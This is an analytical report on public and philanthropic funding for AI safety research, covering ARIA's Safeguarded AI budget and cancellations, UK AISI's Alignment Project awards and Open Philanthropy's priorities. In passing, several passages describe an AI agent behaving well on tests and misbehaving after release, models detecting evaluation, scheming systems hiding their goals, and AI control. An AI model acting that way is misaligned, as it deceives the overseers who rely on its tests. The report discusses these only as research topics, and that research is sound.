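In spring 2026 Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann, its technical specialist, who had "effectively been running" it alongside him, according to ARIA's programme page. Ammann was therefore already committed to the project, so the handover provided continuity but no fresh outside judgement.

Bengio became scientific director in August 2024. When ARIA advertised for a machine-learning organisation in spring 2025, applicants who missed the first deadline could still discuss their ideas with him and the rest of the team.

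Safeguarded AI's interest in cybersecurity predates Kathleen Fisher's time as ARIA's chief executive, although she had led HACMS, the DARPA programme on verified vehicle software. Dalrymple named a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration while her predecessor, Ilan Gur, was in charge. Gur also approved the programme's largest cancellation. Fisher was the incoming chief executive in November 2025 and had taken up the post by the time Ammann became director.

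### Where the £59 million went

ARIA expected to spend the money over three to five years, according to *Funding call*, a notice from C2D3, a data-science centre at the University of Cambridge. ARIA set a funding ceiling for each call, and these ceilings are the best guide to how it divided the budget. It stated them in its calls for theory, applications and machine learning (in April and June 2025). ARIA (2024) gives the ceiling for social scientists, and *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, a public body that advertises funding, gives the ceiling for the platform.

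| Date | Strand | Ceiling | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Theory, first phase | £3.5m | 22 projects |
| April 2024 (estimate) | Theory, second phase, from September 2025 | £1.9m | At least some projects continued |
| August 2024 | Applications, first phase | £5.4m | Nine teams, which ARIA let finish |
| August 2024 (plan) | Applications, second phase | £8.4m | ARIA cancelled it in early 2026 |
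| Late 2024 | Social science, first phase | £3.4m | ARIA planned for two to six teams |
| Late 2024 (plan) | Social science, second phase | £1m | ARIA left this for a later call |
| February 2025 | Platform | £14.2m | ARIA planned for three to six teams |
| April 2025 | Machine learning, first phase | £1m | Up to five teams wrote full proposals |
| June 2025 | Machine learning, main award | £18m | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to tooling |
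| May 2026 | Cybersecurity | £20m | ARIA awarded £22m to eight projects in October |

The figure for the second applications phase is slightly uncertain, because ARIA gave it as £8.4 million at the start of the call and £8.2 million later. The table leaves out ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme.

Up to June 2025, the ceilings add up to £56.8 million, which is within the £59 million budget, but the later figures don't fit. If ARIA paid out every first-phase ceiling in full, moved all £18 million to tooling and then awarded £22 million for cybersecurity, it has committed £67.5 million, even without the second phases for theory and social science. ARIA still gives the total as £59 million. Some calls may have paid out less than their ceilings, ARIA may have added money without changing the headline figure, or part of the £18 million may have gone to cybersecurity.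 If the total is £59 million and the first phases paid out in full, only about £9.5 million of the £18 million could have gone to tooling.

### How much of it paid for theory

Even if ARIA spent its full estimate for the second phase, theory's share of the £59 million would rise only from 6% to 9%. Theory initially looked like a much larger part of the programme because ARIA funded it first. In April 2024, it accounted for all the money ARIA had put on offer. Its share fell to 39% with the first applications call in August, 13% with the platform call in February 2025 and 8% when ARIA advertised the £18 million award that June.

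ARIA was due to decide in March 2025 on the second phase, for work between September 2025 and September 2026. It does not appear to have announced a total for that phase, but it extended at least some projects. ARIA still lists Rosas's project as active, although the first phase ended in September 2025. When Ammann became director, ARIA assured the tooling teams, which include the theorists, that their contracts and funding would not change.

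Theory's current share of the programme is harder to work out because of the £18 million. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann reported moving it to "tooling", which covers theory, the platform and social science, but gave no breakdown. These three previously had combined ceilings of £24 million, including second phases, of which £5.4 million was for theory. If ARIA divided the new money in the same proportions, theory gained about £4 million and now has about 16% of the programme. If the new money all went to software, theory stayed at 9%. The lower figure seems more likely, since ARIA has opened no new theory call and Ammann presented the extra money as a way to build more tools faster.

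Even 9% may be slightly too high for pure theory, because the strand also paid for some prototype software and experiments. But some theorists received substantial sums. The University of Oxford put Staton's award at £682,000, about a fifth of the first-phase ceiling. If ARIA had kept to that ceiling, the other 21 projects would have averaged about £134,000 each, so either the awards were very uneven or ARIA spent more than it had advertised.

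Cybersecurity now has £22 million, which is 37% of the £59 million and about four times the theory strand's ceiling for both phases. In September 2026, a second Innovate UK Business Connect notice, also titled *ARIA*, invited more cybersecurity teams to apply for £2.5–3.5 million each. A single team could therefore receive as much as ARIA had set aside for the first year of theory. ARIA planned to notify applicants on 30 November but reserved the right to fund none of them.

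### How the machine-learning competition ended

The £18 million award was the largest single item in the original budget. ARIA wanted one organisation to develop AI that could help experts write world models, reason consistently from those models, check that an action was safe, and train controllers that perform well within proven limits. Dalrymple expected this work to be dangerous if misused, since an AI system that can reliably meet any specification can also meet a harmful one. He wanted the organisation to guard its methods as well as its models.

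The application rules reflected that concern. ARIA did not let companies or universities host the work directly, though either could set up a separate non-profit body to host it. Proposals could include up to 40 pages on governance, finance and security and up to 10 on the technical plan. Applicants also needed evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award.

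Few organisations could have met these conditions quickly, so ARIA first offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing proposals. It warned them that it might fund none of the proposals. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis had already listed as an open question whether ARIA would attract strong enough participants to the UK for this strand.

Applications for the main award were due to close on 1 October 2025. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would probably not choose a winner. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he saw much less value in a dedicated team. As Dalrymple recalled in ARIA's interview, Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't thought of that option, but he quickly agreed, and so did Gur when they called him.

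ARIA published that account on 28 November, eleven days after the date applicants had expected to hear the result. The cancellation probably happened in September, unless ARIA had extended the deadline.

A conventional funder might have found it harder to stop. Once a call is open, officials are usually expected to finish the assessment, and then face pressure to fund the best proposal they received. ARIA avoided spending £18 million on an organisation its own director no longer thought necessary. Much of the burden fell on the applicants, who had drafted long proposals, and perhaps secured promises from other funders, for a competition that ended without a winner. ARIA had paid up to five teams for this work, but the call was open to everyone, and the other applicants had no such support. Good applicants may be more cautious about answering similar calls from ARIA.

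The cancellation also left the platform's code without a planned long-term maintainer. ARIA had planned for the new organisation to take over maintenance in August or September 2027. Ammann's thesis now lists who will maintain the open-source tools after the programme as an open question.

### Why the gatekeeper lost its central place

In early 2026, ARIA extended the change to the applications strand. It cancelled the strand's second phase, which would have funded two to four teams, in favour of cybersecurity. In May it also renumbered the strands. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in ARIA's documents until then and has meant applications since, so readers comparing documents from 2025 and 2026 can easily confuse the two.

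Ammann's thesis gives two reasons for the new direction. The first is the speed of AI progress, for which it cites measurements by METR and the research group Epoch AI. The second is that countries and companies have become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers. Ammann offers no evidence for the second reason, although it undermines more of the original plan than the first does.

Dalrymple had hoped to change the incentives of everyone developing advanced AI. In his 2024 thesis, he used a simple game-theoretic model in which each player decides whether to keep superhuman AI inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world is safe enough to remove the limits. A player that holds back gives up profit and may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Dalrymple argued that cooperation could still be stable, meaning no player would gain by abandoning it alone, if the wait was under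 15 years and guaranteed systems provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time. A successful demonstration on a power grid would have been evidence that both conditions were achievable.

This explains why the demonstration mattered so much in 2024 and less in 2026. If the parties won't agree anyway, a verified grid controller helps the grid operator but barely changes how companies use their most powerful AI.

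ARIA gave a related reason for cancelling the second applications phase. It had assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI off the open market, but concluded that this had proved false. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that has to pass through it, so once anyone can buy direct access to an equally capable system, an attacker can use that instead. The remaining defence is to make the targets harder to attack.

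ARIA has also moved Safeguarded AI between "opportunity spaces", the broad areas into which it groups its programmes. The programme began in "Mathematics for Safe AI". Ammann still placed it there in May 2026, as did the funding notice in September, but ARIA now places it in "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The new name mentions neither mathematics nor AI safety, which fits a programme whose main products will be secure software and hardware. ARIA has not linked the move to any change in funding, so it is better evidence of how the agency presents the programme than of what the programme does.

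### Correction or drift

These changes can be read either as ARIA promptly correcting an outdated plan or as the programme drifting from its original problem. The case for correction is strongest for the machine-learning strand, because general-purpose models have since produced the verified compression library and the proofs about 123 open-source libraries. An organisation that started in January 2026 with £18 million would have found it very hard to keep up.

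That vindicates Dalrymple's forecast about proofs, but the strand was also meant to compare controllers with and without a proven safety limit. Better proofs about ordinary software do not substitute for that comparison, and ARIA has not replaced it with another experiment.

The case that the programme has drifted rests mainly on its applications. In August 2024, ARIA excluded verified software from its applications call because the agency's mission was to change people's view of what is possible or valuable, and it thought the AI community already considered verified software both. ARIA has now invested £22 million in a field that, by that reasoning, was too conventional for it two years earlier. Private companies have since moved into the field, which makes it harder to argue that the work would not happen without ARIA.

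ARIA has a reasonable answer to part of this. In 2024, people accepted that experts could verify a small program at great expense, but not that a team of two to four people could verify software in everyday use within weeks, which is what the eight projects test. Cybersecurity was also not entirely new to the programme. In its 2024 answers to theory applicants, ARIA named verified software and network intrusion detection as possible applications. Dalrymple's original thesis also included making society more resilient to "rogue AIs", though alongside the gatekeeper and partly through it.

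The intended users of the tools have also changed, though less obviously. Dalrymple originally wanted an alternative to the way companies were developing AI, with its most sensitive work done in secret. In November 2025, he suggested that AI companies could use the open-source toolkit to train their next models in formal reasoning. He saw this as good for both sides, because a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. But this training would also make the companies' general-purpose models more capable, and nothing would oblige the companies to put those models behind a gatekeeper.

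The change to the machine-learning strand is therefore better described as a correction, while the change to the applications is closer to drift. ARIA dropped the gatekeeper demonstration because it no longer expected the agreement that would have made the demonstration important. No one had tried the demonstration and failed, so the objections to gatekeepers for physical systems are about as strong as they were in 2024.

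Ammann has not abandoned such systems. The 2026 thesis lists energy, transport and medical devices as fields to enter once the tools are ready, and mentions a possible further applications call in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year, so a team funded through that call would have a few months to do what ARIA once expected to take nearly two years.

### Audit and outside scrutiny

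ARIA must send its accounts to Parliament each year, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examines them. The auditor's certificate appears in the agency's first annual report, *Annual Report + Accounts 2023–24*. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which the House of Commons ordered to be printed on 15 July 2026, covers the year to March 2026, when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award.

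In an audit of this kind, the auditor checks whether the accounts are fair and whether the agency spent its money on purposes that Parliament authorised. Stopping a competition before making an award would normally raise no problem on either count. The auditor does not assess whether cancelling the competition was a good scientific decision, or whether verified software is a better use of £22 million than a safer electricity grid.

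The explanations for those choices come from Dalrymple, Ammann and ARIA. They are unusually frank, especially Dalrymple's description of the cancellation. An independent assessor would still want to read the proposals from the teams that ARIA paid in 2025, to see whether the competition had lost its purpose or merely lacked a strong candidate. ARIA could release the proposals with the teams' consent, but freedom-of-information law does not require it to.

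## What government AI safety institutes fund

AISI has run three grant schemes for outside researchers. The two smaller ones, the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund, are largely empirical. The Alignment Project is much less so, and it has about three times as much money as the other two combined. The schemes as a group still have a reputation for being largely empirical, which AISI's mission encourages. According to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, the institute exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is.

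### The two smaller schemes

AISI announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and chose 20 projects, each eligible for a seed grant of up to £200,000. The grants were meant to make society more resilient to AI failures in places such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. UK AISI groups the projects by theme. Some are developing ways to share AI models securely, or studying what can go wrong when AI agents operate computers and telecom networks. Others aim to stop AI from using photographs to work out where people are. The theme closest to theory concerns AI agents that play games with one another, but even there the researchers are studying whether competition or collusion emerges, rather than trying to prove which strategies rational players would settle on, as a game theorist would.

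The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000. It covers problems such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *Grants* told applicants that their research might feed into the institute's tests of AI models and its policy advice. Like ARIA, AISI asked for research that would not otherwise happen. A theorist could have applied, but the fund was better suited to experiments than to long attempts at a theorem, because the grants were small and meant to produce results that testers could use.

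### Theory in the Alignment Project's agenda

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder in the field, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

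Applicants could ask for £50,000 to £1 million, and occasionally more. Their research had to address either how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions or how to stop systems that do. Researchers call the second kind of work "AI control", and it is one of the project's funding categories.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists fields roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and putting complexity theory, game theory and learning theory before experiments on models. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, UK AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas that the safety community underrates. One outside reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". UK AISI told applicants who asked that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical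 studies, in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wanted to recruit people who had never worked on AI safety. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), a message to users of the proof language Lean, he named experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification. He thought verification could secure the software on which AI safety depends, which is close to what ARIA's cybersecurity projects now do, and could put mathematical results about safety into a form that a computer can check.

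Complexity theory was on the list partly because complexity theorists know how a weak checker can test the work of a far stronger machine. Suppose a supercomputer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns C. Repeating the work by the usual method takes a billion individual multiplications. A laptop can instead pick a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C contains any mistake, the two results will differ at least half the time. After 20 random choices, the probability that a wrong answer goes undetected is below one in a million, however the supercomputer produced it, as long as it could not predict the choices.

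People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves need a similar check. Two of the Alignment Project's seven advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, are theoretical computer scientists, and both praise it on UK AISI's website for seeking provable guarantees. Lincoln does so because a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", which here means an AI system searching hard for any loophole. The random check of multiplication withstands it. Unlike multiplication, though, a "safe plan" has no exact definition, so a theorist first has to find a precise question whose answer would be useful.

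UK AISI also wants researchers to map the possible outcomes of training, much as physicists map the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam. Two training runs of the same design can produce one model that memorises its data and another that learns general rules. One quantity researchers might use is the "local learning coefficient", which measures how much a model's parameters can change around a solution without making its performance much worse.

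Suppose a model has one adjustable number, w. If its error is w², the error stays below 0.0001 across a range of w 0.02 wide. If its error is w⁴, the range is 0.2 wide. The width is proportional to the error limit raised to the power 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, and these powers are the learning coefficients. Singular learning theory, the field behind this measure, predicts that when two solutions fit the data equally well, an idealised learner will favour the one with the lower coefficient.

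This is theory about the kind of neural network that companies train now. Most of ARIA's theorists work on mathematics that doesn't depend on any particular AI model.

### How AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those (59%).

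The first stage of applying to UK AISI's Alignment Project mattered most, and it relied on a short form. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. AISI researchers reviewed the forms. Each shortlisted applicant then had a few weeks of help from one of these researchers to write a full proposal, which must have been especially useful to economists and physicists new to AI safety. The researchers who helped took no part in the final assessment, in which a separate panel made recommendations and a selection board decided.

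AISI required every proposal to pass five criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team could deliver. ARIA had told its theorists to "spike", so a proposal that was brilliant in one respect and weak in another had a better chance there. Suppose a mathematician has a promising new definition of what it means for an AI system to have a goal, but can't name anyone who would use it soon. The mathematician might well fail at AISI on actionability alone, because AISI asked how people would apply the findings in practice and how the research related to the needs of industry or regulators.

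UK AISI's payment terms also favour work that can be scheduled, which puts speculative theory at a disadvantage because nobody can promise a proof by a set date. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones, and may ask for some of the money back if a team fails to finish and has no valid reason. ARIA, by contrast, wanted its theorists to change problems if their first choice turned out to be too hard. UK AISI doesn't exclude speculative theory, however, since it accepts research papers as a final product and told applicants that it would not favour immediate impact over longer-term effects.

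### What eleven of the awards are for

Announcements by AISI and the winners' institutions give enough detail to sort eleven of the 60 awards. AISI described three of them. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada, and *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) describes two. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) and *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) describe one each.

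The table classifies each project as theoretical, empirical or mixed. Projects that mainly produce mathematical models count as theoretical, and those that mainly produce working systems count as empirical. A project is mixed if it needs both kinds of work and neither is clearly the main one.

| Project | Leaders | Main product | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy, Stanford | A general model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system | Theoretical |
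| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Yale; Stephen Morris, MIT | Economic models of how rules and information affect AI | Theoretical |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | Alex Smolin, Toulouse; Piotr Dworczak, Northwestern | Probably economic models | Theoretical |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Provable guarantees for groups of AI agents | Theoretical |
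| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Ben Van Roy, Stanford | An account of the data an AI system needs to reflect honest human preferences | Mixed |
| Online fine-tuning against resistant behaviours | Linglong Kong, Alberta | Statistical theory, and a test of whether corrective training works | Mixed |
| Rare-event risks for language models | Bei Jiang, Alberta | Statistical methods for measuring very low failure rates | Mixed |
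| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A training method based on physics, and tests of it at scale | Mixed |
| Simulated high-energy physics data | Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Data with a known structure, for experiments on how AI learns | Empirical |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | An AI system that is meant to be safe by design | Empirical |
| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, Tübingen | Benchmarks, datasets and ways to reduce the problem | Empirical |

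Bergemann and Morris's project is the most clearly theoretical. They are economists who study how the information people receive affects what they do, and they will apply the same methods to AI. For example, suppose a hospital is deciding whether to show patients' records to an AI system that chooses between two drugs. The right drug adds one unit of health, and the wrong one takes away nine. Without the records, nobody can tell which drug is right, so the hospital gives neither and the patient's health doesn't change. With them, a system that shares the hospital's aims chooses the right drug, and one with harmful aims chooses the wrong one. If the chance that the system has harmful aims is q, the expected result per patient is (1 − q) − 9q, or 1 − 10q. The hospital should share the records only if q is below 10%.

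The project also covers "memory design". Suppose testers give an AI agent 100 tasks before releasing it. An agent that keeps count could behave well on those and misbehave on the 101st. If the real tasks look like the tests, an agent with no memory of earlier tasks can't distinguish the 101st from the first, so the tests are evidence of how it will behave after release. But such an agent also can't learn its user's preferences. An economist can analyse this trade-off without running an AI system. The Tübingen team will study the same danger in real models by measuring whether the models can detect that they are being tested. AISI's grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

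Silverstein and Ganguli's project is harder to classify. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. The usual methods resemble a ball rolling with friction through a hilly landscape until it stops in a valley, and nobody can predict which one. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction so that the ball keeps moving. Researchers can then use physics to calculate the share of time it spends in each part of the landscape. If safe solutions took up 90% of that time, stopping at a random moment would produce a safe solution with probability 90%. This assumes the run is long enough to explore the whole landscape, and real training may end much sooner. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale and try to steer training towards aligned solutions. It could reasonably be called empirical, since the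 theory already exists.

Ganguli had also already received funding for alignment work, and so is not one of the newcomers Irving hoped to recruit. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists Ganguli among the people who shared $16.6 million from Open Philanthropy.

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system called Scientist AI. One component tracks where web text came from and how trustworthy it is, to help the model separate fact from opinion. A second proposes hypotheses and a third checks them, and these two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue hidden aims.

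LawZero's checker resembles ARIA's original gatekeeper, but it is a trained model that can make mistakes, not a proof checker. It can judge claims that nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether a news report is reliable. Scientist AI counts as empirical in the table because people will have to test it to find out how well it works.

Bengio advises the Alignment Project and is scientific director of Safeguarded AI, and ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's funders. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but it did not explain in its announcement of the grant how it handled this one.

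Jiang's project is the closest of the eleven to ARIA's original aim of limiting the probability of harm, although it uses statistics instead of proof. If a model answers n randomly chosen prompts without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million prompts.

Rare-event statistics can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a very small probability of failure. Suppose a failure happens only when three errors occur in order, each with a probability of 1 in 100. A researcher can run 10,000 conversations to see how many reach the first error, run 10,000 more from that point to see how many reach the second, and do the same for the third. Multiplying the three estimates gives about one in a million, from only 30,000 conversations. But the estimate doesn't include failures that happen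 in other ways, just as a certificate doesn't cover anything missing from its world model.

By this classification, four projects are theoretical, four are mixed and three are empirical, but others might classify several differently. Two of the four theoretical projects are uncertain, because Jin also promises tools for policymakers and developers, and the classification of Smolin and Dworczak's project is a guess based on its title and their field. Duchi's and Kong's projects are not counted as theoretical but may turn out to consist mainly of theorems, although Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong works, describes Kong's as a test of whether correcting a model in real time is effective. The number of theoretical projects could therefore be anything from two to six.

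The other 49 awards could make theory's share of the total much higher or lower than it is among these eleven. Even if the eleven were a random sample, finding four theory awards among them would be consistent with theory making up anything from about 10% to 70% of the 60. They are not a random sample, because AISI picked three to show the range of the portfolio and institutions chose to publicise the other eight.

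Even so, AISI may well be spending more on theory than ARIA. The Alignment Project's £27 million is five times the £5.4 million ceiling for both phases of ARIA's theory strand, so AISI would exceed that ceiling if more than a fifth of the project's money went to theory. Theory usually costs less because it needs little computing. But if four in every eleven projects were theoretical and each cost half as much as any other project, theory would still receive about 22% of the money.

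However, AISI funds different mathematics from ARIA. None of the eleven projects appears to involve category theory, which dominates ARIA's list, or to develop certificates for a proof checker. AISI's theorists mostly come from economics, statistics and learning theory. Van Roy's project is the nearest to agent foundations because it studies how a catastrophically misaligned system could arise, even though no one yet has one to examine. But it starts from the training process and does not investigate what goals or rational agency are.

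### ARIA and AISI compared

| | ARIA's theory strand | AISI's Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The programme director, with advice from reviewers | AISI's researchers draw up a shortlist, then a panel and a selection board decide |
| Grant size | About £160,000 on average if ARIA spent its first-phase ceiling, with large differences between projects | £50,000 to £1 million, and about £450,000 on average if all £27 million went to the 60 projects |
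| Length | About a year, with a second year for some | Usually 6 to 24 months |
| What counts as success | Mathematics that other teams in the programme can build on | Delivering what the team and AISI agreed, such as papers, code, experiments or prototypes |
| Must theory bear on today's AI models? | No | Not formally, but it must address dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and applicants must explain how people could use it |

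ARIA chose theorists whose work might combine into one language. If nobody finishes the language, or the platform's builders don't adopt it, much of the work loses its intended use. AISI's projects barely depend on one another, so Bergemann and Morris can succeed even if Silverstein and Ganguli fail. But nobody is responsible for combining the 60 results, and such a portfolio could produce many good papers without making any AI system safer.

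The Alignment Project is only partly publicly funded. ARIA, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several foundations have helped fund it since its launch. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others added £12 million. AISI's announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's total funding. Each funder may score proposals by its own criteria, so a company can influence which research on the dangers of its products gets its money. Under the project's terms, however, grant recipients own whatever they invent.

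### Canada, Australia and the United States

The four Canadian awards are worth C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year and some computing resources. They bring the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme to 16 projects. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the programme, also funds non-mathematical social research, including experiments on how AI can correct misinformation in English and French, and a project on AI safety through Indigenous governance. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project's funders in February 2026.

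In the United States, DARPA's AI Quantified programme funds work to establish mathematically what an AI model can be relied on to do and under what conditions, a kind of guarantee that ARIA's gatekeeper does not need.

### A second round that did not open

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants in eight countries and promised a second round that summer. By August, a notice on the website for UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated, without giving a reason, that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

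AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round. More than 700 proposals had failed, so many teams may have been waiting for that round. The existing projects are also short. A two-year grant that began in February 2026, when AISI announced the winners, will end in early 2028, only a few months after Safeguarded AI ends.

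## What private foundations funded and what they passed over

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has come mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which supplied more than half of the total in late 2024. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures on where to give.

People who say that philanthropy narrowed the field could mean that foundations gave theorists less money than before, spent so much more on experiments that theory's share fell, or discouraged theorists from applying. There is good evidence that the largest funder discouraged some kinds of theory, fair evidence that theory's share fell, and much weaker evidence that theorists received less money than before.

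### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed in January 2022, offered up to $1 million for projects of up to two years. The projects had to work with deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Applicants could choose from four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback that trains AI systems, making AI truthful, and interpretability, or working out what happens inside a neural network.

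None of these directions called for theorems, formal proofs or research on agency. Theorists could still win grants, and Open Philanthropy's list of recipients includes David McAllester, known for his work in learning theory, under measuring and forecasting risks. One version of that list gives a total of $14.5 million, and another gives $16.6 million. Because Open Philanthropy had asked for one kind of research, these grants do not show that it had stopped funding other kinds.

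Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is more informative because it covered far more of the field and marked the funder's preferences. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. It starred eight favourites, left ten areas unmarked, and put a dagger beside three where it would set a high bar. It encouraged applicants to avoid those three if they had a choice.

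The areas with the most room for theory had very different marks.

| Research area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Star | Ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Theories of what neural networks tend to learn, and why |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Small networks that researchers can understand fully |
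| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Dagger | Careful arguments about risk, and possibly research on the nature of agency |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Entirely new technical agendas |

The remaining dagger was for more transparent model designs, which is mostly engineering.

Open Philanthropy was keen on at least one theoretical problem, rare misbehaviour. Its detailed guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP*, described this as a favourite topic for people "with strong theoretical backgrounds". Suppose a model misbehaves only when some internal quantity rises above 5. In 10,000 test runs, the quantity averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 4. Counting failures shows only that the chance of misbehaviour in any one run is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the quantity follows a bell curve, a researcher can extrapolate and put the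 chance at about 1 in 3.5 million.

That extrapolation could be badly wrong. For example, the model might be in an unusual situation in 1% of runs, where the quantity varies 50% more. The 10,000 runs could easily look the same, but the true risk would be about 16 times higher. A good theory would tell researchers when they can extrapolate safely. Open Philanthropy preferred them to start with cases where they could check the answer with a very large number of runs. Even a successful method would produce an estimate, which is weaker than the proven upper limit that ARIA's theorists want from a certificate.

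Open Philanthropy hoped that theorists studying inductive biases could work out how likely training is to produce a scheming AI, one that hides its real goals. It required them to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic cases, check their claims against real neural networks, and do research that could feasibly apply to systems such as language models. Most of ARIA's category theorists would have failed to meet these conditions, because their mathematics does not depend on any particular kind of AI.

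Open Philanthropy marked agent foundations with a dagger and set a high bar for funding it. It wrote that it "may also be interested" in research on agency if the applicant had a strong record in philosophically difficult fields, and it preferred projects with some connection to experiments. It set the bar high because the topic had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because Open Philanthropy's staff might not be able to recognise a good proposal. The second reason concerns the funder's ability to judge the research rather than the quality of the research.

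Open Philanthropy's high bar did not rule out funding. Its guide cited Vanessa Kosoy's account of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that ARIA also funded, as an example of useful writing about an agenda. For new moonshots, Open Philanthropy also expected to consider planning grants of three or six months so that applicants could develop an idea before requesting more funding.

Open Philanthropy's 21 areas did not include formal verification or category theory. Anyone could propose work outside the list, but Open Philanthropy gave priority to proposals within it.

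### What the grants show

An unofficial October 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's public grants found $28 million for technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million for other technical safety work, including theory. The news site Transformer gave a similar figure, roughly $12 million, for technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

The count took a few hours and relied on one person's judgement about which research agenda each grant belonged to. It left out grants for training researchers, which came from a different budget. Most of the evaluation money came from a single call for benchmarks, and a call that large can reduce theory's share of funding even if theorists receive as much as before. However, the count also showed that technical grants outside evaluations had fallen significantly, so theorists were competing for less money.

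Staffing was partly responsible. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that the organisation had too few people to assess proposals and had found it hard to hire more. He was also surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving admitted in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI made technical safety research more worthwhile. An overstretched funder tends to choose work that its staff can judge quickly, which puts unusual theory at a disadvantage even if nobody dislikes it.

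The most direct evidence about agent foundations comes from a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In December 2024 the recommender wrote that most agent-foundations work fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar, and guessed that many of the organisations Good Ventures would not fund could draw on only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In SFF's then-latest round, such organisations faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high. These are one person's estimates, and they cover several kinds of organisation besides those working on theory.

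In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, the share of events categorised as "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The number of these events hardly changed, from six of nine in the early period to about five of 82 in the latest, even though the latest period is much shorter. The category includes forecasting and broad strategy as well as theory, and the dataset covers recent years more thoroughly. The fall in share is therefore much better evidence that other work grew than that theory shrank.

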